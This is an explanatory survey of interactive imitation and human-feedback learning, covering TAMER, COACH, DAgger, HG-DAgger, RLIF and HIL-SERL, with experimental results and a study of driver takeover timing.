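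TAMER averages the features of the credited steps, weighted by their credit, and makes one update with the result. In a model with one weight for each steering action, all starting at zero, and a step size of 0.3, the press with the delay correction lowers the weight for "straight" by 0.2 and the weight for "towards the kerb" by 0.1. Steering away from the kerb now has the highest weight. Without the correction, the press lowers the weight for "away from the kerb" by 0.3, which leaves the two worse actions with higher weights. Even the corrected update lowers the weight for driving straight more than the weight for the actual mistake, because straight driving fills two of the three credited steps. The trainer has to press at other moments too before the model can distinguish the mistake from driving straight.

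Knox and Stone used a delay distributed uniformly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds for Mountain Car. Nineteen people each trained an agent for three runs of twenty attempts, with the first run counted as practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well within three attempts and the other within twenty. On average, the human-trained agents beat the three-attempt version throughout. They beat the twenty-attempt version for the first five attempts and then did about as well as it did. The agents trained by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the twenty-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

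Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the linear model with a neural network that takes in screen images. They kept the delay correction but applied it to the error, so that each step near a press counts as a separate training example with the penalty

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²,

where w is the step's credit. They assumed a delay anywhere from 0.2 to 4 seconds. In a car that makes ten decisions a second, one press would then apply to 38 of them.

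A network that takes images as input has far more than 22 weights to learn. Warnell and colleagues reduced the work by training the image-processing half beforehand, without a human, to compress and reconstruct frames from random play. They also stored every button press and reused it in later updates. With 15 minutes of feedback, they trained an agent that beat humans at the Atari game Bowling, and trainers often produced agents that outscored the trainers themselves. Several reinforcement learning methods of the time reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 on that game after days of training. A learner that copies demonstrations is usually limited by the demonstrator's skill, so feedback has an advantage here, though Warnell and colleagues showed it on only one game.

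### How much the delay correction matters

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used simulated trainers to measure how much ignoring delay hurts learning. The learner had to find its way through an eight-by-eight maze, and the trainer gave +1 for each step that brought it closer to the goal and −1 for any other step. One version of the learner simply added this feedback to the game's own reward, as if it were immediate. When the feedback was immediate, this version did better than DQN, a standard learner that received no feedback. When they delayed 60% of the feedback by one step and 10% by two steps, the advantage disappeared. They warn that feedback can harm a learner that ignores delay, but in the maze results they describe, it only stopped helping.

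Their own method, DQN-TAMER, keeps two models apart. One is Deep TAMER's Ĥ, and the other, Q, estimates the long-term reward from the game. The learner takes the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a).

The weight on the human part, α_h, is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it halves about every 7,000 steps. DQN-TAMER did best in the experiments even though its delay correction wrongly treated delays of zero, one and two steps as equally common. When the simulated trainer left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the game. Less frequent feedback slowed all the methods that used it, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. In a demonstration with a real person, a small robot car learned to get through a maze even though the camera reading the trainer's facial expressions mistook praise for criticism, or the reverse, about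 15% of the time.

The exact length of the delay window may not matter much either. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, compared three windows on a simulated course where the learner had to follow the edges to reach a goal. With a 300-millisecond window, the learner reached the goal in 68.8% of attempts and spent 12.4% of its steps in forbidden areas. The figures were 70.8% and 9.7% at 600 milliseconds, and 75.8% and 11.9% at 1,000 milliseconds. No window was best on both measures, and the differences are small for five training runs each. The test was also undemanding, because the person pressed the keys while watching recordings, so a badly timed press could not change what the learner did next.

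Recorded demonstrations graded by button press are close to a pre-labelled dataset. Poole and Lee gave one learner ten good demonstrations, fifty poor ones and a person's button presses on the poor ones. Another learner copied the ten good demonstrations. On a route along the edges, which few of the poor demonstrations followed, the copying learner succeeded 85.4% of the time and the learner with the extra data 70.8%. On a route through the middle, which many of the poor demonstrations followed for a while, the copying learner succeeded 71.0% of the time and the other 94.7%. The two learners used different algorithms, so the button presses do not account for the whole difference. But a person can only grade behaviour that has been recorded, and the poor demonstrations contained little to reward on the edge route.

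People may give much the same feedback on recordings as they give live. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment in which trainers' feedback differed little whether they thought the agent could learn or thought they were criticising a fixed performance. A team could then collect presses in advance and reuse them, provided that each press is a judgement of the action alone.

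### Praise that depends on what came before

MacGlashan and colleagues tested that condition with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. Participants first learned whether earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward).

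The dog's behaviour was scripted. For two episodes it behaved as its label suggested, and in the third every dog took the alright route, so all participants judged the same first step from the same square. The median score was praise (+24) among those who had watched a bad dog, but punishment among those who had watched an alright dog (−23.5) or a good dog (−18).

TAMER's designers had expected trainers to raise their standards, and had chosen a model that gives way to new feedback for that reason. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with the same drift in another way, by comparing scores only within a short time window and turning them into preference labels. MacGlashan and colleagues instead build the dependence into the learning rule. They propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage function,

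A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the learner might take under that policy. The advantage is therefore positive if an action is better than what the learner usually does.

Take a car near the kerb, and suppose that steering towards the kerb is worth 0, driving straight 6 and steering away 10. A trainer who follows the advantage function would give these scores:

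| What the car usually does | V | Towards the kerb | Straight | Away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always steers towards the kerb | 0 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Half straight, half away | 8 | −8 | −2 | +2 |
| Nearly always steers away | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

A trainer praises the car for driving straight if it has been driving worse than that, but criticizes the same action once the car has learned something better. Praise for steering away falls from 10 to 0 as steering away becomes a habit. This would explain why trainers press the button less often as training goes on, even if they aren't tired.

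The dog experiment only partly fits this. When a dog that always takes the alright route takes it again, the advantage is zero, but participants gave it a clearly negative score, about as low as the score from those who had watched a good dog. Perhaps they were comparing the alright route with the best one, which they had seen in the instructions. The study is therefore good evidence that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that it follows this formula.

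### How COACH learns from a press

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, on this idea. Whereas TAMER learns to predict the press and then picks an action, COACH has no model of the trainer and uses each press to change the policy directly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly classes TAMER as replacing the task's reward and COACH as guiding the policy's updates.

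The policy gives each action a probability π(s, a), which depends on adjustable numbers θ. After feedback f on action a, the update is

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

The gradient ∇π is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and criticism moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π corrects for the learner taking common actions more often, which would otherwise lead it to update them more. In a simple case with two actions and a standard form of policy, one press of "good" worth +1, with a learning rate of 1, raises an action's probability from 50% to about 62%. If the action already has a probability of 95%, the same press barely changes it. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, these updates on average increase the expected total reward, and the policy settles at a local optimum, where no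 small change would improve it.

A press often refers to a stretch of behaviour, so COACH also keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones fade:

e ← λ e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), then θ ← θ + α f e.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast they fade. At each step, the algorithm adds the action from a few steps earlier to the trace, to allow for the teacher's reaction time.

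MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose a new movement every 33 milliseconds. The trainer held a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. For the +1 and −1 buttons, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved in a little under half a second. For the +4 button, λ was 0.9999, so an action kept about 70% of its credit after two minutes. This let the trainer praise either the last moment or everything the robot had done so far. The reaction-time correction was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds.

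The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes: following a ball, hiding from it, keeping a fixed distance from it, going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and driving to the cylinder. The last used a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, and pressed +4 to reward the whole journey. The robot then drove to the cylinder without the ball.

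TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, and it tended to forget. MacGlashan and colleagues traced this to its use of button presses as target values. Suppose five quick presses, which are added together, have taught TAMER to predict 5 for staying near the ball, and it predicts 4 for driving forward. If the robot stays and the trainer presses "good" once, the new target is only 1, so TAMER lowers its prediction for staying. If that prediction falls below 4, the robot drives off just after the trainer praised it for staying. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

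The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and deliberately let praise fade and varied its strength. This favours COACH in the comparison, because such feedback suits it but not TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues present the robot results as a qualitative case study and give no numbers for how well each behaviour worked.

### When the trainer scores in another way

COACH's guarantee depends on trainers who score by advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) asked what happens if trainers instead report only the immediate reward of each step, or give 1 for the action they wanted and 0 for any other.

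Both methods can choose the wrong action when given immediate rewards. Shah and colleagues give an example in which moving right earns 10 at once, and moving left earns 4 and then another 10 one step later. A reward's value is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Moving left is therefore worth 4 + 10γ, which is more than 10 only if γ is above 0.6. COACH leaves out γ and counts later rewards in full, so it moves left even when γ is 0.3. TAMER chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, so it moves right even when γ is 0.9.

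According to their analysis, the original COACH also settles on a poor policy when trainers give 1 or 0, while TAMER learns correctly from such feedback if it tries enough actions. They accept the earlier argument that COACH converges with advantage feedback. Nobody has proved what TAMER does with advantage feedback. It had some difficulty in Shah and colleagues' simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, though they point out that it has done well elsewhere.

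Their own variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γ to the power t. They prove that it converges under all three ways of scoring if the trainer is consistent. However, they cite evidence that people seldom score by immediate reward, so the case in which TAMER fails outright may be uncommon.

### What it means when the trainer does nothing

TAMER skips its update when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have looked away or left. COACH does too, since feedback of zero changes nothing. Loftin and colleagues think this often discards information. Dog trainers commonly reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat can conclude it did something wrong.

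In 125 of 227 online training sessions, trainers usually rewarded correct actions and did nothing about wrong ones, so they were more likely to stay silent after a mistake than after a correct action. In 93 sessions, they usually responded to both. They mainly punished mistakes and left correct actions without comment in only six sessions, and rarely responded at all in three.

Their model has three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action they consider correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one they consider wrong with probability μ₋. The probability of silence is

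(1 − ε) μ₊ + ε μ₋ after a correct action, and

ε μ₊ + (1 − ε) μ₋ after a wrong one.

If a trainer mainly rewards, with ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, silence follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. For a learner that initially considers an action equally likely to be right or wrong, one silence lowers the probability that it was right from 50% to 14%. If the trainer mainly punishes, with the two silence rates swapped, one silence raises that probability to 86%. If both rates are 0.1, silence leaves it at 50%.

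Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. SABL assumes a strategy for the trainer at the start, while I-SABL infers the strategy during training. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin et al. (2014) had already found that both learned faster from real users than algorithms that treat feedback as a number. They tested this on a task in which an action does not affect the next situation.

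This reading of silence can mislead the learner when the trainer praises less over time. Suppose the trainer in the example has taught the car to steer away from the kerb, the learner is 95% sure that this is right, and the trainer stops praising it because it has become routine. If the learner still assumes the same strategy, one silence lowers its confidence to 76% and a second to 33%, and it starts to abandon a correct action. COACH learns nothing from silence, so it would leave the action alone, but it also misses the information in the first minutes of training, when the same trainer is silent because the car did something wrong. Loftin and colleagues recognise that trainers may change strategy in response to the learner, but their model keeps the silence rates fixed.

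The feedback people give most often may also not be the kind a learner needs. When Poole and Lee removed all the "good" presses from their recordings, the results barely changed. They therefore depended mostly on the "bad" presses, which trainers who mainly reward would rarely give.

### Showing the trainer where the learner is unsure

A trainer who chooses when to press does not know which presses would help most. The learner can display its uncertainty and let the trainer decide how to respond, rather than asking about uncertain cases as in active learning. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 51 people who trained Tetris agents over the internet, as often as they liked for a week.

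Sixteen participants used the ordinary TAMER interface. Another sixteen also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game. The remaining nineteen saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about each placement, which was high if the board was unlike those the agent had already received feedback on. Li and colleagues saved the agents and later had each play 20 games without a trainer.

| Interface | Button presses compared with the ordinary interface | Mean lines cleared after training |
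|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 926.5 |
| Shows performance | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Shows uncertainty | 390% more | 645.1 |

The people who saw the uncertainty gave feedback almost five times as often as those with the ordinary interface, and their agents cleared about 30% fewer lines. The increases in feedback were statistically significant but the differences in lines cleared were not, so the study does not establish that the display made agents worse. Still, the large increase in feedback brought no visible benefit.

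Li and colleagues found that, after the early games, trainers who saw the performance chart gave feedback mostly on a narrow range of boards. Those who saw the uncertainty chart also gave a lot of feedback on boards with a high pile in the middle, which the researchers thought unlikely to help the agent. They suspected that these trainers were trying to reduce the uncertainty shown on the chart instead of teaching the game. This was easy to do, because pressing either button reduced it, whether or not the judgement was sound. Within the same group, trainers who kept their feedback more focused trained better agents.

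Li and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the agent deliberately chose moves with lower predicted scores whenever feedback became rare. That too made trainers press more often, but those agents also performed worse than agents that always chose the move with the highest predicted score.

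## Teachers who correct the learner or take over: DAgger and HG-DAgger

A teacher who can do the task can show the learner a better action instead of grading the one it took. The simplest way is behaviour cloning. A computer records the situations a teacher meets and the action the teacher takes in each, and the learner trains on those pairs as it would on labelled photographs. For example, ten hours of video from a careful driver can become a pre-labelled dataset in which each frame is labelled with a steering angle.

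A cloned policy still makes small errors, and each one can take the car to a part of the road that the film doesn't cover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a bound on the effect of these errors, which Ross and Bagnell had proved shortly before. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every tenth of a second outside the lane. If the policy differs from the teacher in a share ε of the situations the teacher meets, its average total cost can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. For a ten-second drive of 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, that is up to 10 more steps outside the lane than the teacher, on average.

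In the worst case, all the errors come at the start. An average error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps allows a 10% error rate at the first step and none afterwards. If a first-step error puts the car on the pavement for the rest of the drive, one drive in ten spends all 100 steps there, an average of 10 steps per drive. With errors spread evenly over the drive, the average would be about 5 steps, but doubling the length of the drive would still roughly quadruple it.

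The cost grows much more slowly if the car can get back on course. Let u be the most that a single error can add to the total cost if the teacher drives from then on. Ross and colleagues prove that a policy with an error rate of ε in the situations its own driving leads to has an extra cost of at most uTε. With u = 1, the bound for the same 100 steps and error rate of 0.001 is 0.1 instead of 10. If one error can ruin the whole drive, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

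The two bounds define ε over different situations, though. Cloning can reach an ε of 0.001 on the part of the road where the teacher drives and still do far worse near the kerb. To reach 0.001 in the situations it gets into itself, the learner needs labels for those situations.

### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' method for collecting those labels is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

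1. The teacher does the task, and the learner clones the recording.
2. The learner does the task with its new policy, and a computer records the situations it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The learner adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep whichever policy does best in validation. The learner's driving determines which situations need labels, and the teacher has to label all of them. In a variant, the teacher also controls a share β of the steps, and β shrinks each round. This keeps the clumsy early policies from filling the dataset with situations that later policies never reach.

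With unlimited driving in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT is enough to produce a policy whose gap to the teacher is at most uTε plus a constant. With only a few drives per round, the guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of uT, which means thousands for 100 steps. The term ε is the error of the best single policy on all the collected data, so the bound is useful only if some policy can copy the teacher in those situations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also stresses this condition.

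The experiments needed only 20 rounds. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person steered with a joystick around a track that floats in space, and the learner predicted the joystick's position from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled frames. Cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries from mistakes. With the same number of labels, DAgger trained a policy that almost never let the car fall off the track after five rounds of training, and never did after fifteen.

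In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and so its demonstrations never showed how to get away from one. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those moments, and later policies learned to jump free. The best version travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,250.

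The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner read words letter by letter and used each guess to help predict the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter as input gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. An error changes only a small part of the next input in this task, so there is less compounding for DAgger to prevent.

The size of the gain also depends on the teacher. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares cloning and DAgger, using 4,000 simulated episodes for each and three algorithms as teachers. DAgger improved meaningfully on cloning mainly when the teacher had full information. With the other two teachers the improvement was marginal, and with one of them training took more than twice as long.

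### Letting the teacher hold the wheel

A planning program can label any frame, but a person finds this hard when the steering wheel is disconnected from the car. If control switches at random between teacher and learner, the car responds to the teacher only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the steering. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a known problem in aviation, where pilots who sense that they have lost some control overcorrect and make the aircraft oscillate. The labels then record the teacher's struggle with the controls instead of the teacher's normal driving.

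HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) instead lets the teacher decide when to switch control. The learner drives while the teacher watches. When the teacher thinks the car has become unsafe, they take the wheel, bring the car back to safety and press a button to return control. Only the frames in which the teacher is driving become training data. This makes the teacher responsible for safety during training, so Kelly and colleagues advise against the method where a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

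Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 metres, in a random lane. The learner received seven numbers, such as its speed and its distance to the next obstacle in each lane. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 human labels, and then received five more batches of about 2,000 labels each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner gained more control, and the researchers suspect that the apparent steering delay was spoiling the labels by then.

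Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. Each policy was tested over roughly a kilometre of driving. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's had no collisions and stayed on the road. One collision in a kilometre is too few to distinguish the methods, and they present the result only as a reason for further tests. The budget also counts only labels, not the time the teacher spent watching.

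Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a danger threshold. The learner was an ensemble, and they recorded how much its members disagreed each time the driver took the wheel, then averaged the last quarter of these values. In simulation, drives that started below the threshold had about one twelfth as many collisions per metre as those that started above it. A robot could request a takeover when the disagreement rises above such a threshold.

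However, HG-DAgger's data is not fully on-policy. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that a long stretch of human driving can take the system far from where its own policy would go, so the teacher must stay close to what the learner does. The paper still describes the results of human-gated methods as strong.

### Four ways to learn from the same takeover

In the drifting-car example, the takeover leaves 70 frames of the car's driving and 20 of the driver's. HG-DAgger discards the car's 70 frames. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning, which uses those frames as evidence of what the teacher will tolerate. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats the takeover as a penalty. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system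 called HIL-SERL, which gives both sets of frames to a reinforcement learner.

| Method | The car's 70 frames | The driver's 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discarded | The learner copies the steering |
| Expert Intervention Learning | The last stretch counts as bad and the rest as good enough | The learner copies the steering |
| RLIF | The last frame earns −1 and the others 0 | Further experience to learn from, good or bad |
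| HIL-SERL | Experience, with a reward only if the task succeeds | Both experience and demonstration |

In Expert Intervention Learning, the learner gives every action in every situation a cost, Q(s, a), and takes the cheapest. Each part of the recording puts a constraint on those costs:

- Q(s, a) ≤ 0 for actions that were good enough
- Q(s, a) > 0 for bad ones
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for the teacher's action a and every alternative a′ during the takeover

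The penalty is the amount by which a cost breaks its constraint. If going straight has a cost of 0.5 in a frame where the driver did not intervene, the penalty is 0.5 and training lowers the cost. If going straight has a cost of −0.3 in a frame just before the takeover, the penalty is 0.3 and training raises the cost.

Spencer and colleagues argue that a learner needs the first two constraints because copying recoveries teaches it only to recover. They construct a case in which HG-DAgger copies every recovery perfectly but still does arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for one. On a real one-tenth-scale car learning a right turn, Expert Intervention Learning took longer than HG-DAgger to stop colliding but drove more smoothly. HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 560 steps, of which the person controlled 223, and Expert Intervention Learning after 1,120, of which the person controlled 311.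 Cloning still hit obstacles after 1,680 steps of human driving. HG-DAgger's final policy weaved because it had learned mostly from sharp corrections. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the person.

In simulation, Expert Intervention Learning also needed the fewest labels. Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the teacher stepped in, and found that intervening too early prevented mistakes the learner needed to make, while intervening too late gave it little to learn from. In another simulated task, where the teacher judged similar-looking situations inconsistently, both takeover methods learned faster than DAgger at first but then stopped improving. Korkmaz and Bıyık object that methods of this kind use fixed rules to interpret the frames where the person didn't intervene, without modelling why the person left the robot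 alone.

### When the takeover is the penalty

HG-DAgger and Expert Intervention Learning both assume the teacher's corrections are worth copying. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. Many people can recognise bad driving without being able to correct it well, so Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, learns from the decision to intervene.

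The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and steps without a takeover get 0. The learner uses ordinary reinforcement learning, so the penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 29 steps ahead counts as about −0.75, so it would still affect the start of the drift at second four. Engineers therefore don't have to decide how long the bad stretch was, which Expert Intervention Learning requires.

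Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated teachers of varying skill. A score of 100 is the level of a good reference policy.

| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walking on two legs | about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
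| | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
| | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

With RLIF, a teacher who could barely walk trained a learner that walked well, but the method still needs a good way to judge actions. Interventions depended on a separate estimate of how good each action was, which was often much better than the teacher's own skill. The teacher stepped in with a probability of about 95% when its own action looked better than the learner's by more than a set margin, and about 5% otherwise. With randomly timed interventions, the learner trained by the weakest walking teacher scored only 19.1. Luo and colleagues also found that a less accurate estimate led to worse policies.

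In the same table, HG-DAgger scored 25.2 at hopping when it copied the weakest teacher, well below the 64.8 that plain cloning from recordings reached. With the best walking teacher, RLIF scored lower than a version of HG-DAgger with frequent random takeovers, which reached 112.7.

With a real person supervising, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, succeeding in every test after six rounds and 20 minutes. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth 95% of the time. The person has to intervene when the robot is idle as well as when it makes mistakes, because a robot that stands still receives no penalties if nobody steps in. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reduces the signal further, to an emergency stop with no correction, and also tests it with delayed human reactions.

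### Corrections as practice material

Unlike RLIF, HIL-SERL uses information about whether the task succeeded. An operator first spends about five minutes collecting 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure to train a classifier that supplies the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations before the robot starts practising. When the robot gets stuck or goes badly wrong, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse.

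The system keeps two stores of data, one for demonstrations and one for practice. Corrections go into both, and the robot's own attempts go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its data from each store, so the learner sees a correction more often than an equally long attempt of its own. It doesn't have to copy the correction, because it adjusts its estimate of an action's value towards

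r + γ Q(s′, a′),

the reward now plus the discounted value of the next situation. If the robot finds a faster way to finish than the operator showed, that way gets the higher value. The operator should avoid repeatedly carrying the robot all the way to success, however, because the learner then overestimates the value of its own position.

HIL-SERL reached 100% success on all twelve individual tasks, which included inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Most took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the timing belt took six. On ten of the tasks, Luo and colleagues compared it with HG-DAgger, which averaged 54.2% success with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. The other two tasks, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip and flipping an object in a pan, don't suit live corrections, so the comparison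 there was plain cloning. Across all twelve tasks, the comparison policies averaged 49.7% success and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, against 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL.

For two tasks they also separated the effects of the corrections and of the reinforcement learning:

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning from 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% |
| HG-DAgger | 29% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning from 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% |
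| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% |

Live corrections added 17 and 6 percentage points over the fixed dataset for a learner that only imitates, and raised success on the dashboard task from 0% to 100% for one that could also practise. However, the corrections took more human time. At about ten seconds each, 200 demonstrations take roughly half an hour plus resets, while an operator supervised the memory card training for an hour and a half. More demonstrations might not have closed the gap, since going from 20 to 200 on the flipping task left cloning at about 47%.

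Researchers have since used similar corrections to fine-tune large robot models that take in images and language. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises such systems for applying reinforcement learning to the whole task at once rather than in stages, and for not explicitly handling changes in what the cameras see.

### Whether cloning needs the help

All of this work assumes that errors in cloning grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this depends on how the learner trains and how one counts errors. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the policy for giving low probability to the teacher's action at each step. Reward models and language models also train on this loss.

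The older analysis limits the average share of steps on which the policy and the teacher differ. Foster and colleagues instead limit the probability that the two differ at any point in a whole drive. The policy and the teacher follow the same path until they first differ, so this probability is the same whether it is measured on the teacher's drives or the policy's. The calculation therefore doesn't need to account for distribution shift. Extra cost arises only on drives where the two differ, and it is at most T per drive.

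With n recorded drives and |Π| candidate policies, the logarithmic loss keeps that probability to about log|Π|/n, however long the drives are. Suppose this ratio is 0.01 and T is 100. Ignoring constants, the older analysis of cloning bounds the extra cost at T² × 0.01 = 100, the length of the entire drive. The new analysis lowers the bound to T × 0.01 = 1, which equals DAgger's bound when u = 1. Foster and colleagues prove that no method, interactive or not, can do better in general.

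The result depends on three conditions. First, the candidate policies must include the teacher's own. Second, the policy must share its parameters across time steps, so that a longer drive supplies more evidence about the same rule. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth returns for cloning and DAgger keeps its advantage, but almost nobody builds policies that way. Third, the teacher must always act the same way in the same situation. If the teacher varies, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T², although interactive methods have the same worst case.

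Foster and colleagues tested the prediction using neural networks of the same design as teachers and learners, which guarantees the first condition. Longer episodes did not make cloning noticeably worse relative to the teacher in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. They did make it worse in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences need a more complex policy.

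Human teachers rarely meet the first condition. A linear rule applied to a tiny image can't reproduce how a person plays Super Tux Kart, and Kelly and colleagues' driver could see far more than the seven numbers the learner received. Foster and colleagues leave mostly unresolved what happens when the condition fails, so their result undermines the usual theoretical argument for DAgger more than the experimental evidence.

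Foster and colleagues also construct examples, which they call somewhat contrived, where interaction helps for other reasons. In one, the teacher's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action can correct any first action. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can learn just the correction. In another, one situation would reveal which of two possible teachers the learner is copying, but neither teacher ever reaches it. A learner that seeks out that situation can identify the teacher within a few episodes, but DAgger can't because it doesn't explore deliberately.

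Their comparison counts whole drives, whereas Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labelled situations and prove that interactive labels can then beat cloning. In simulated control tasks, interactive labelling, alone or combined with recordings, consistently did better than cloning if an interactive label took only modestly more effort than a recorded one. The takeover of the drifting car gives 20 labels for nine seconds of the driver's time. A driver who demonstrates for nine seconds gives 90, so each label from the takeover takes four and a half times as long. As the car improves, the driver has to watch for longer between takeovers, and each label takes more time.

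## When people take over, and what a late takeover teaches

A takeover produces steering labels only from the moment the driver takes the wheel, so the labels the learner gets depend on when the driver decides to act. Methods that learn from takeovers rely on assumptions about that decision, and researchers often test them with simulated teachers that follow the same assumptions. Studies suggest that real people decide when to take over differently from how these methods assume.

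### What makes people step in

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how drivers react when an automated car starts to drift without warning. In a simulator, the car followed a bend until its steering went slightly off at a preset moment. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The researchers varied the time budget, which is how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. The average margin left at takeover, in seconds, was

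margin = 0.33 + 0.36 × time budget.

The drifting car in the earlier example starts to drift at second four and would touch the kerb at second ten, so the driver has a time budget of six seconds. By the formula, a typical driver would take over about 2.5 seconds before the car reached the kerb, at about second 7.5. That is 3.5 seconds after the drift starts. With a budget of two seconds, the driver would react in just under a second. Drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to react for each extra second they had. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may respond to accumulated error, so that a small error over a long time counts as much as a large one over a short time.

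The same driver also reacted differently from one trial to the next, which accounted for about 61% of the variation in the model's predictions. Differences between drivers accounted for about 35%. A method that assumes a fixed delay would therefore often be wrong, even if engineers measured the delay separately for each teacher. Every trial contained a steering fault, so these drivers had more reason to be alert than someone an hour into an ordinary drive.

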